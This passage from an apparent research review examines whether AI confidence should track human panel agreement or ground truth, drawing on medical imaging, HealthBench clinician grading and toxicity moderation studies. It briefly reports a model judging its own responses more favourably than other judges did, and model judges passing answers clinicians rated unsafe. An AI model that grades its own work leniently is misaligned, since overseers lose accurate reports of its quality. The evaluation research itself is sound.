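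Most people are wrong about which planet is closest to Earth on average over time. The answer is Mercury, because Venus and Mars spend long periods on the far side of the Sun, much farther away. If five reviewers say Venus and five say Mars, a model that matches them gives Mercury no chance and has a DistCE of zero. A model that gives Mercury 95% and Venus 5% has a DistCE of 0.95, close to the worst possible.

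### Using predicted agreement to divide the work

The chance that people will agree with a model can also help developers decide which items need a human, even when it isn't the chance that the model is right. On subjective tasks, a developer can estimate how a crowd would vote on an item and have the model abstain if its own probabilities are too far from that estimate.

Jung and colleagues use the same idea to guarantee their judge models' agreement with people. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, say 10%, and collects human verdicts on a few hundred examples. The procedure starts with a very high confidence threshold, counts how often the judge and the humans disagree above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement. If they disagree on 5 of 100 examples, the limit at 90% confidence is about 9%, so the threshold passes. The procedure lowers the threshold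 step by step until the limit exceeds 10%, then uses the last threshold that passed. Items below it go to a stronger judge model, and if no judge is confident enough, the system abstains.

Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement on a set of summaries of online posts. They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, using a chain of three older models that ended with GPT-4-turbo. The chain met the target in 90.8% of the splits and judged 55.7% of the items. Accepting GPT-4-turbo's verdict whenever its stated confidence was at least 90% covered 89.6% of the items but met the target in only 42.0% of the splits.

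The items the judges abstained on were also harder for people. In a test on chatbot conversations, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on those items, compared with 90.2% on the rest. So the system sends people the cases they are most likely to disagree on, and one person's verdict may not settle them.

The procedure assumes that disagreement falls as the judge's confidence rises, which did not always happen with GPT-4. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to produce a better confidence score. The network takes the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example verdicts. It learns to give clearly higher scores to items where humans agreed with the judge than to items where they didn't. With this score, the procedure met its agreement targets more often across several datasets and judge models.

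Another test checks whether a model can replace a human annotator. The Alternative Annotator Test (Calderon et al., 2025) leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining annotators. The model passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a study of how language models work internally, applied the test to two models used as judges, with three graduate students labelling 50 examples for each task. Both models passed. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite did well enough against two of the three students and Gemini-3-Flash against all three. However, the researchers allowed the models to be somewhat worse than the person they replaced, and three students are a small group to generalise from.

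All these methods count a model's mistake as a success if people make the same mistake. For example, if most annotators wrongly believed that Venus is the closest planet, a judge's preference for a response that says so would count towards a 90% agreement target. This is acceptable if the purpose is to save annotators' time, since they would have made the mistake anyway, but not if someone reads "90% agreement" as "90% correct".

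### Choosing the target

In most cases, human judgement is the standard only if no later fact could show the whole panel wrong. A biopsy could do so for the scan, and a calculation could do so for the planets. When such a fact is possible, confidence should refer to the outcome, and votes are only evidence about it. This holds even if nobody ever performs the biopsy, because there is still something to find out. If votes are all the developer has, the model can still report how many reviewers would agree, as long as it doesn't present that number as the chance of being right.

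No independent fact could settle how offensive a reclaimed insult is, so the vote share is the right target for the model's confidence, provided that the developer says whose votes they are. If a later panel votes differently, opinion has changed and the developer needs to recalibrate the model to new votes, but this doesn't show that the first panel was wrong.

A written rule can replace human judgement as the standard. Baan and colleagues cite Röttger and colleagues' distinction between annotation that describes people's various beliefs and annotation that prescribes one belief for everyone to apply. If a platform defines a banned insult as any use of a listed word, ten moderators who miss the word are all wrong, whatever they think of the message.

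Many everyday questions combine matters of judgement with matters of fact. When people choose the better of two summaries, preferring shorter sentences is a matter of taste, but checking the original document can reveal an invented detail that they all missed. A developer can ask about accuracy and style separately. Similarly, people's judgement is the standard for whether a reply is kind, but the person who received it can say whether it comforted them.

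## Evidence from medical AI

Medicine is one of the few fields where the outcome sometimes becomes known after experts have given their opinion. A surgeon may remove a lump that a radiologist called harmless, or a patient may return a year later with a tumour that everyone missed. Researchers can then compare a model with both the opinion and the outcome. They rarely do, and when they do, they usually measure the model's accuracy but not its confidence.

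### How often opinion stands in for the outcome

In *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, O’Shea, Sharkey and colleagues (2021) examined 186 studies from 2016 to 2020 that used neural networks to look for cancer in radiological images. Half of the studies used a definitive reference standard, such as tissue examined under a microscope, follow-up of the patient or a better kind of scan. Only five gave a reason for their choice of reference standard. Definitive standards are easier to obtain for cancer because doctors routinely biopsy suspicious lumps.

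Research on treatment uses outcomes as the standard much less often. Kaul and Khurshid (2026) argue in *Position* that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes. They started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models. Of these, 789 nominally concerned treatment, and 702 of those (89%) used guidelines or human opinion as the correct answer. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that involved real outcomes.

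Kaul and Khurshid also show how a written standard can be wrong about a patient whose outcome is known. A 28-year-old woman had been hospitalized nine times in a year with pancreatitis, and ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, cured it. They turned her case into a multiple-choice question, with "effective, with low certainty" as the right answer. They ran two automated checks from a benchmark, in which a language model compares answers with the drug's official label. The checks accepted "ineffective" as correct because a label covers only approved uses. When the model could also read the case report, it chose the right answer. One question built to expose a flaw can't show how common the flaw is. Pharmacists also verify the benchmark's questions.

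A hospital can discover such problems by testing a tool itself. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital, observing 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, as they evaluated five AI tools. All five tools had high published accuracy, measured against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations in the hospital's own pilot tests.

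The managers began to question the labels. One tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by finding the closest match in an atlas, but they use different atlases, and the same radiologist may read the same image differently on another day. Further tests do little to settle who is right. Another tool drew the borders of brain tumours, which radiologists also disagree about. Biopsies and long-term records could have provided an outcome to check the mammogram tool against. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the labels recorded the experts' answers but not the practices experts use to cope with uncertainty. They studied only one hospital, and a tool can also perform poorly because the patients or scanners differ from those it was trained on. But in their study, high agreement with expert labels did not predict whether radiologists would find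 a tool good enough to use.

### Majority votes and adjudication

Some researchers try to improve the panel instead of replacing it. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. Three retina specialists graded 1,813 images separately, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

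The individual specialists detected between 74% and 82% of the images that had at least moderate disease according to that consensus. Their majority vote detected 88%, missing 25 of 210. In 22 of those 25, the majority had seen no retinopathy at all. The majority vote wrongly flagged only 10 of the other 1,603 images.

These figures give a rough idea of f in blind review. If a model wrongly cleared an image, a single specialist would have made the same mistake 18% to 26% of the time, and the majority about 12% of the time. This assumes that the model's misses are typical of diseased images, which they may not be. When a separate group of ophthalmologists graded the same images, the most common cause of error was overlooking a microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. If a model also overlooked the faintest ones, reviewers would confirm its mistakes more often.

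The choice of standard also changed how much progress the researchers measured. The AUC for moderate disease rose from 0.952 with an older model to 0.986 with their improved one when they used the majority vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 when they used the consensus. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks images, so these results aren't evidence about calibration.

A panel's consensus is an opinion, and another panel might reach a different one. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read the same 1,100 chest X-rays. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means no reliability.

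| Finding | Two individual radiologists | Two majority votes | Two panels after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion helped with fractures because radiologists who had overlooked one generally accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. It did not help with nodules, where the radiologists also disagreed about whether a faint spot was real. On one image of a possible collapsed lung, both panels discussed the case and reached opposite conclusions. When a developer reports that a model matches "the panel" on nodules, that result depends heavily on who was on the panel.

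### The same model against experts and against tests

A few studies have scored the same model's answers against both reviewers' judgments and the truth. The cleanest comparison comes from *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, a 2020 study of networks that tell melanoma from harmless moles. Using 804 images, the researchers trained some networks on dermatologists' diagnoses and others on biopsy results, then tested each group against both the diagnoses and the biopsy results.

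| Trained on | Accuracy against dermatologists | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' diagnoses | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy results | 64.5% | 73.8% |

A clinic that could test only against dermatologists' opinions would have chosen the networks trained on those opinions, even though those networks were almost 10 points worse at identifying melanoma.

These accuracies have a consequence for calibration. If the confidence of the networks in the top row matched the dermatologists' agreement, it would average 75%, which is 11 points too high when judged against the biopsies. This gap is calculated from the accuracies, not from the networks' actual confidence.

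*Performance of a deep-learning algorithm for referable thoracic abnormalities on chest radiographs*, a 2021 study of people attending health screening, used CT scans as the stricter standard. The algorithm's AUC was 0.77 against CT and 0.87 against radiologists' consensus on what was clearly visible in the X-ray. Of the 618 cases in which CT had found abnormalities, radiologists looking back at the X-rays could see something in 405 and see it clearly in 227. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from no longer counting the abnormalities that were hardest to see. That is fair for judging whether the algorithm can replace a radiologist reading X-rays, but a patient would want to know about the excluded abnormalities too.

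Comparisons between studies are much weaker evidence. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for detecting gastrointestinal luminal pathologies*, a 2022 meta-analysis, found that AI detected 90.5% of cases in studies that used expert opinion as the standard and 79.8% in studies that used tissue samples. The second figure has a confidence interval from 38% to 96%, so the difference could easily be due to chance or to which patients the studies included.

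### HealthBench and clinician-level agreement

Language models write free text, which can rarely be checked against an objective test such as a biopsy. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, relies on clinicians' opinions throughout. Clinicians write the criteria that a good answer should meet, and the language model GPT-4.1 checks whether each answer meets them. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgments with clinicians' and concluded that the model had reached "clinician-level agreement".

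Kaul and Khurshid examined what that conclusion implies about accuracy. They used the 5,105 items about whether an answer was factually accurate, each labelled by two clinicians.

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both clinicians: accurate | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

By simple counting, GPT-4.1 agreed with a given clinician 78.5% of the time, and the two clinicians agreed with each other 75.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 therefore fits in with the clinicians as well as they fit in with each other. But nobody recorded which answers really were accurate, and very different truths are compatible with the same table:

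1. Assume that GPT-4.1 and both clinicians are right whenever all three agree. This covers 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 items.
2. On the other 1,725 items, suppose that the truth is always the opposite of GPT-4.1's verdict. GPT-4.1 is then right on 3,380 of 5,105 items, or 66.2%, and the clinicians' labels are about 88% accurate.
3. Now suppose that the truth on those 1,725 items always matches GPT-4.1's verdict. GPT-4.1 is then 100% accurate, and the clinicians' labels are 78.5% accurate.

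The rate of agreement is the same in both cases. The 66.2% minimum holds only under the assumption in step 1. If all three were wrong together on 5% of the items they agreed on, GPT-4.1's accuracy could be as low as 62.9%.

Neither extreme is likely. Using the majority verdict of the three graders would make GPT-4.1 91% accurate and the clinicians 88%, but GPT-4.1's own verdict decides the majority whenever the clinicians disagree. This method therefore has the same flaw as other reference standards that include the model's own output. Only an independent check of the facts could narrow the range properly.

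The table also shows, independently of either construction, that GPT-4.1 passed 246 (55%) of the 451 answers in which both clinicians found an error, and 93% of the answers that both considered accurate. If the clinicians were right whenever they agreed, t is 0.93 and f is 0.55 on those items, which makes GPT-4.1 more lenient than the invented lenient reviewer, whose f is 0.40. A grader that called every answer accurate would have agreed with a given clinician 78.8% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4.1 did.

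Kaul and Khurshid accept that people are the right judges of empathy and ethics, but they doubt that a benchmark captures even what clinicians know about clinical facts. In HealthBench Professional, a later version, they traced about 86% of the criteria about clinical facts or decisions to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies of actual practice find that doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Doctors who are out of date account for some of that gap, but some may come from knowledge of individual patients that clinicians leave out when they write criteria.

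### Model judges compared with clinicians

Several studies from 2026 tested newer models as judges. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026), Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations and had four models answer the shortened versions. A good response would admit that information was missing or ask for it, rather than answer confidently anyway. Four AI judges from different companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) assessed the responses, and two independent clinicians assessed a sample of 50 without knowing the judges' verdicts.

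The judges approved between 66% and 84% of the sample, while the stricter clinician approved 52% and the other approved 70%. The number of judges who approved a response can serve as a rough measure of confidence.

| Judges who approved | Responses | Stricter clinician approved | Other clinician approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 31 | 74% | 84% |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 0% | 50% |
| 2 of 4 | 6 | 33% | 67% |
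| 1 of 4 | 3 | 33% | 100% |
| 0 of 4 | 6 | 0% | 0% |

Treating the judges' unanimous approval as certain would have overestimated the stricter clinician's agreement by 26 percentage points and the other clinician's by 16. With only 31 unanimous approvals, the stricter clinician's true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The two clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the whole sample, so four unanimous judges predicted the stricter clinician's verdict roughly as well as the other clinician did.

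The test was flawed, since 24 of the 33 distinct prompts behind the sample broke off in the middle of a word and 14 could still be answered. But when Afrasyab kept only the responses to clinical questions that really lacked important information, the gap between the judges and the human consensus grew from 21 points to 29. The study also shows why a model shouldn't judge its own responses. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its responses as wrongly confident, while the other three judges rated 30% of them that way.

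Model judges are not always lenient. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) compared model judges with physicians on five sets of cases that physicians had already scored. The table shows the best of three leading models on each set.

| Cases | Physicians agreed with each other | Best judge agreed with physicians |
|---|---|---|
| NEJM Healer | 77% | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
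| Emergency department | 88% | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| NEJM case conferences | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) |
| Grey Matters management cases | 95% | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Choosing the best model for each set after seeing the results overstates how well the judges perform, since no single model matched the physicians on all five sets. On the landmark cases, Gemini reached 68%, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. On the case conferences, all three were harsher than the physicians, with average scores of 71% to 80% compared with the physicians' 88%. A developer therefore can't correct for a judge's leniency on one task and reuse the correction on another.

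Buckley and colleagues instead fine-tuned a smaller model, PrecepTron, on examples that physicians had scored. Training it on 93 scored responses from just two of the landmark cases raised its agreement with physicians on that set from 46% to 61%. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies without new human grading. These results are good evidence that a physician panel's scores are predictable, but they don't show that the scores are right. PrecepTron may also have learned the panel's scoring habits. It gave one borderline diagnosis top marks, which Buckley and colleagues suggest may reflect leniency in the physicians' scores it was trained on.

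Two other studies are evidence against the idea that model judges are always lenient or always disagree with experts. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of model judges scored clinical safety almost a point lower than clinicians did. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found that a jury of models matched an expert panel's scores more closely than a second human panel did. For diagnosis scores, one measure of agreement with the expert panel was 0.68 for the jury and 0.40 for the second panel, but the other measure was nearly equal, at 0.44 and 0.41. The second panel rescored only 30 cases.

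### Missed failures behind high agreement

*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti et al., 2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how much an agreement rate can conceal. A judge checks whether each of 100 AI-written notes preserved an instruction to seek emergency care. In both versions of the example, the judge misses five unsafe notes and raises five false alarms.

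| Unsafe notes among the 100 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Agreement with clinicians | Share of unsafe notes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0% |

Well-built systems rarely make serious errors, so the second row is closer to the conditions in which a hospital would want to rely on a judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a real case from an evaluation of decision support for children's doctors. The judges agreed with physicians on a graded scale of safety, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. If a developer trained a model's confidence on such verdicts, even an answer that was certainly unsafe would get a confidence of about 89% or more.

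*SycoEval-EM* (2026) contains a milder case. Its judges assessed whether a model playing a doctor gave in to a patient who pressed for unnecessary care. On 95 conversations, they agreed nearly perfectly with each of two clinicians, with kappas of 0.96 and 0.94. But one clinician found that the model had avoided the issue in 5% of conversations, and the other in 11%, while the judges never used that category. This doesn't undermine the study's main result, which was about giving in, but it would badly mislead anyone who used the same judges to measure how often models avoid an issue.

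Clinicians sometimes disagree too much to provide a stable reference. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI system flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists read the same transcripts and applied the same guidelines, but their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair. The system's measured accuracy therefore depended on which urologist the researchers treated as correct. The wording of a judge's instructions can matter as much. In an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

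Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend deciding in advance, for each criterion, whether clinicians who disagree should settle who is right or the researchers should report the range of opinion. Many studies don't make this decision. In one review of 49 healthcare studies that used model judges, 13 had no human expert check the judges.

### Cases on which the experts split

Averaging over clear and disputed cases can make a weak model look like an expert. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a calculation in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. Suppose 60% of doctors choose the majority label on each of 100 cases. Another doctor who votes like the rest will match the majority on about 60 cases, with roughly a 1 in 60,000 chance of matching at least 80. Tossing a coin will match about 50. If 90% of doctors choose the majority label, the doctor will match about 90,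 while the coin will still match about 50. The doctor's lead over the coin grows from 10 points to 40, although the doctor's skill may be the same.

One test used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, with three other radiologists for comparison. When the five were unanimous, the comparison radiologists agreed with them 95% of the time on average. When the five split three to two, the comparison radiologists agreed with the majority 63% of the time.

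The gap between radiologists and models also varied with how much the reviewers agreed. For medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists had an F1 score of 0.98 on unanimous cases, and Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 scored at least 22 points lower. The F1 score combines the share of findings detected with the share of detections that are correct. On cases with a three-to-two split, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while three models averaged 0.76. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 trailed the radiologists by 2 points overall but by 35 points on the unanimous cases. The overall figure alone would have made the model look nearly as good as a radiologist.

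Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how far the experts agreed, particularly when overall performance is below 80%. This is sensible, but it has two limits. First, their 60% ceiling applies to a person who votes like the panel. A model that always predicted the majority would score 100%, like the oracle that Baan and colleagues built. Second, unanimous radiologists can all be wrong, so a model that scores below them may occasionally have detected something they missed. Pacemakers and tubes are easy to see, however, so in those cases it is more likely that the models were worse.

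### Calibration against a panel or an outcome

The evidence so far in this section concerns accuracy, ranking or agreement between graders. There is much less evidence on calibration itself. *SCALE* (2026), a study of models that read tissue images, notes that researchers almost never report calibration.

Some medical AI studies check a model's confidence against an outcome. *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, published in 2025, compared the predicted risk of malignancy with the proportion of lesions that turned out to be malignant, and found that they corresponded well. Pathologists still have to read the tissue and can disagree, but their diagnosis doesn't depend on the ultrasound reader's opinion.

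Other studies check confidence only against a panel. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), three models rated their confidence in a diagnosis from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a rating of 4, for example, as 80% confidence, and counted a diagnosis as a success if at least one of three dermatologists had listed it for the same case. All three models were overconfident even by this generous standard. Their confidence in their first choice also hardly varied from case to case, so a clinic couldn't have used it to decide which patients needed a human. The comparison doesn't show how often the models or the dermatologists were right about the disease.

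A model can be well calibrated to agreement if its developers aim for that. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) describes statistical models that predict agreement in readings of breast-cancer slides. It reports each model's calibration intercept and slope, which would be 0 and 1 if calibration were perfect. The better of two models had an intercept of −0.10 and a slope of 0.98, so when it predicted an 80% chance of agreement, readers would have agreed about 78% of the time. The other had an intercept of 0.23 and a slope of 1.00, so its 80% corresponded to about 83%. The set of slides was small, but the forecasts are explicitly about agreement, so nobody should mistake them for the chance of cancer.

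*AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) is similarly careful. It compares a language model's confidence with experts' ratings of possible causes of long hospital stays and readmissions, and calculates an ECE. But it warns that this does not test probability calibration, because the model's confidence and the experts' ratings were about different claims.

Calibration also seems to get worse where experts disagree. *SCALE* grouped cases by how much pathologists agreed and found markedly higher calibration error on the disputed ones in all eight models it tested. But labels based on pathologists' opinions are least reliable in disputed cases, so some of the measured error may come from errors in the labels. Separating label errors from the models' miscalibration would require a standard from outside the panel, like the patients' own reports in the knee-pain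 study.

No published study seems to score one medical model's confidence against both a panel and a biopsy or follow-up, so the two calibration errors can't be compared. The skin-cancer study had both kinds of label but compared accuracies. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (De Luca, Menna and colleagues, October 2026) came close. The researchers gave ChatGPT-4o images and descriptions of 90 growths on the surface of the eye, 40 of them cancerous or precancerous. Tissue samples had established every diagnosis, and three specialists had also agreed on a diagnosis for each growth without seeing those results. ChatGPT-4o was right about 71 of the 90 growths (78.9%). Its kappa was 0.58 with the specialists and, calculated from the published counts, also 0.58 with the tissue results. But the researchers asked the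 model only for a single diagnosis, not for how sure it was.

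## Evidence from content moderation

Moderators rarely get an independent check on whether they were right to remove a post, as a biopsy can check a diagnosis. The answer depends on the standard used. A moderation score can estimate whether readers would find the post toxic, whether a moderator would remove it, or whether it breaks the platform's written rule.

Suppose a woman posts an insult that a stranger sent her and asks how to respond. Suppose also that 60 of 100 readers who see the post on its own call it toxic, and that 30 of 100 moderators working quickly would remove it. The platform's rule lets people quote abuse they have received. The right confidence is 60% that such a reader would call the post toxic, 30% that such a moderator would remove it, and close to zero that it breaks the rule. If the platform removes every post that more than half of readers would call toxic, it will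 delete this one even though its rule allows it.

The European Commission reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the EU in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms and conditions. But most research on moderation confidence uses readers' or annotators' opinions as the standard.

### Perspective and what readers perceive

Perspective is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has scored the toxicity of text from 0 to 1 since 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Three to ten raters tagged each training comment, and its label was the share who called it toxic. According to Google's documentation, reproduced by ModsysML, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. Google was therefore open about the fact that Perspective predicts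 agreement, and in the same documentation it advises against using the service for fully automated moderation.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API. They report that its scores match neither the level of agreement among annotators nor how common toxicity is, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose a score of 0.9 is exactly right on such a dataset, with nine toxic comments receiving it for every harmless one. On a forum where harmless comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one, a comment with the same score has only a 50% chance of being toxic.

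The published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but raters could tag a comment that met either condition. Jigsaw then retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Anyone who had recalibrated the earlier version would have corrected a model that was no longer in use.

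Researchers also used Perspective's scores both to label training data and to grade the resulting models, so a model that had learned Perspective's mistakes was marked correct for repeating them.

Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31 as its last day and offers no help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can keep studying it.

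### Disagreement and costly mistakes

A platform can use a model's confidence to find posts that divide people or automatic decisions that are likely to be serious mistakes. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested whether one score can do both. The October audit used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Yadav tested a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and costs $0.000025 per comment. The vendor, which Yadav doesn't name, advertises the model's calibration.

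The model had an ECE of 0.25 against the vote shares. The dataset deliberately included extra disputed comments, but the error was larger, at 0.33, on a random sample of ordinary traffic. In that sample, an average of 49% of raters flagged the comments that the model scored at 0.97. Isotonic regression, a recalibration method that can reshape the whole confidence curve, reduced the error on ordinary traffic to 0.13.

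Yadav then checked whether the model was least sure about the quarter of comments that divided raters most. Its confidence identified them with an AUC of 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Yadav got an AUC of 0.75 from the same model by asking six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult, and averaging how undecided the answers were. The 0.46 therefore can't be mainly due to noise in the measure of disagreement, which came from only a few raters per comment and would make any signal look weaker. But the six-question method did little better than chance on a hate-speech dataset from another platform, so a developer would need to test it again for each task.

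Even without the extra questions, Perspective, which learned from vote shares, detected disagreement better than the cheap model. On 435 comments that several models scored, its confidence had an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the cheap model. Its ECE was also low, at 0.09. But Perspective was trained on Civil Comments, and half of the 435 comments were toxic by majority vote, which is the mix its scores are calibrated for.

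For the second use, Yadav assigned a penalty of 5 units to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one, and 0.5 to sending any comment to a human. If p is the probability that a comment is toxic, the average penalty is 5p for leaving it up and 1 − p for removing it. Yadav used the vote share as p.

| Vote share for "toxic" | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saving from human review |
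|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | −0.25 |
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |

The last column compares human review with whichever automatic action costs less. Review costs less than either action only when the vote share is between 10% and 50%. It saves the most at one in six (about 17%), where leaving the comment up and removing it cost the same. Raters disagree most at 50%, but there automatic removal costs no more than review. A platform should therefore send reviewers the comments near 17% if it wants to avoid costly mistakes, or those near 50% if it wants people to judge the most contested comments.

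The model's raw confidence reduced costs more than the six-question signal did. A summary of the cost across all levels of human review was 0.504 for raw confidence, 0.542 for the six questions and 0.546 for choosing comments at random. An ideal ranking would have scored 0.417.

Yadav shows that this was largely a coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity so much that a raw score of 50% corresponded to a vote share of about 24%, close to the 17% at which review reduces expected loss most. After recalibration, sending reviewers the comments nearest to 50% did worse than choosing comments at random. Ranking comments by the expected loss from the automatic decision brought the score back to 0.505, and this method doesn't rely on the model's errors happening to help. Raw confidence also lost its advantage over the six questions when leaving up a toxic comment was treated as only twice as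 bad as removing a harmless one.

For a platform that enforces a written rule, p in the cost calculation needs to be the probability that the comment breaks the rule. Raters' votes on toxicity don't provide that probability.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, found a similar split in a November study of cyberbullying on Instagram. Five annotators graded each comment using a written rubric with examples. All five chose the same severity grade for only 4.1% of the 9,553 comments in the main analysis. That figure exaggerates their overall disagreement, because the analysis left out more than 95,000 comments that most annotators had judged not to be bullying. Still, the rubric didn't produce agreement on the harder question of how severe the bullying was.

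The model's uncertainty was hardly better than chance at finding the comments that divided annotators, with an AUC of 0.54. It was still useful for choosing which comments to send to people. When the researchers set aside the 30% of comments the model was least sure about, the model matched the majority label on 77.0% of the rest. Adding perfect knowledge of how much annotators disagreed raised this only to 77.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

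Recalibration improved the model's average match to the votes but not its ability to identify divisive comments. Bisharat and colleagues estimated the best match a model could achieve, given that five votes are a small sample of opinion. Temperature scaling closed half of the gap to that limit, and a slightly more flexible adjustment fitted to the votes closed 67%. Retraining the model on the votes before applying the adjustment raised this only to 70%. Fitting the adjustment to one vote per comment worked as well as fitting it to five, and Tao and colleagues found the same on other data.

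### False alarms and misses

Moderation systems also differ in the kind of mistake they make. *Safety-Flag*, the September benchmark that found general-purpose models substantially overconfident, tested them on equal numbers of harmful and benign items from seven safety datasets, and two of the models made opposite mistakes.

| Model | Benign items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE on benign items | ECE on harmful items | Overall ECE |
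|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.730 | 0.030 | 0.368 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.063 | 0.310 | 0.127 |

OLMo had the lowest overall ECE of the five models in the main ranking, but it missed more than half of the harmful items, more than any other model in the ranking. A platform that chose its moderator by ECE alone would have picked OLMo.

The separate errors for benign and harmful items are easy to misread, because even a perfectly calibrated model would have them. Suppose a model flags 100 posts with 80% confidence and 80 are harmful. It is right about all 80 harmful posts and wrong about all 20 benign ones, so it looks underconfident on the first group and extremely overconfident on the second. The two columns therefore mostly repeat the information in the false alarms and misses. Moderators don't know in advance which posts are harmful, so they need to know how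 often a flag is right.

How often a flag is right depends on how common harmful posts are. On the benchmark, where half the posts are harmful, about 52% of Llama's flags and 82% of OLMo's are right. If only 5% of posts were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, the figures would fall to about 5% and 20%. A post flagged by Llama would then be barely more likely to be harmful than an average post. Temperature scaling on the balanced items can't correct for this, because it moves every probability towards or away from 50%, while a platform with few harmful posts needs to lower the probability of harm for every post.

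The results for guard models, which developers train to apply safety policies, depend heavily on what their confidence is compared with. In *Safety-Flag*, they raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models and were better calibrated on average. When Yadav compared five guards with readers' opinions of 435 comments, their AUCs were between 0.57 and 0.83, while Perspective's was 0.95. Llama Guard 3, which both studies tested, had the lowest AUC and an ECE of 0.43. Yadav attributes these results to developers tuning guards to catch clear policy violations, not to rank borderline rudeness. Perspective had the advantage of familiar data, but a guard's confidence is still a poor guide to what readers will think.

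### Whose perception the score predicts

Readers' opinions also depend on who the readers are. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed to some extent about 85% of comments, and their personal experience of harassment was one factor that influenced their ratings.

Hartmann and colleagues summarize two influential studies by Maarten Sap and others. The 2019 study found that academic toxicity classifiers disproportionately flag African-American English, a pattern researchers also found in Perspective. The 2022 study found that raters' identities and beliefs affect what they label toxic. If raters mistake a dialect for rudeness, a model trained on their labels will confidently remove more harmless posts in that dialect, and a calibration check against the same raters will make its confidence look justified.

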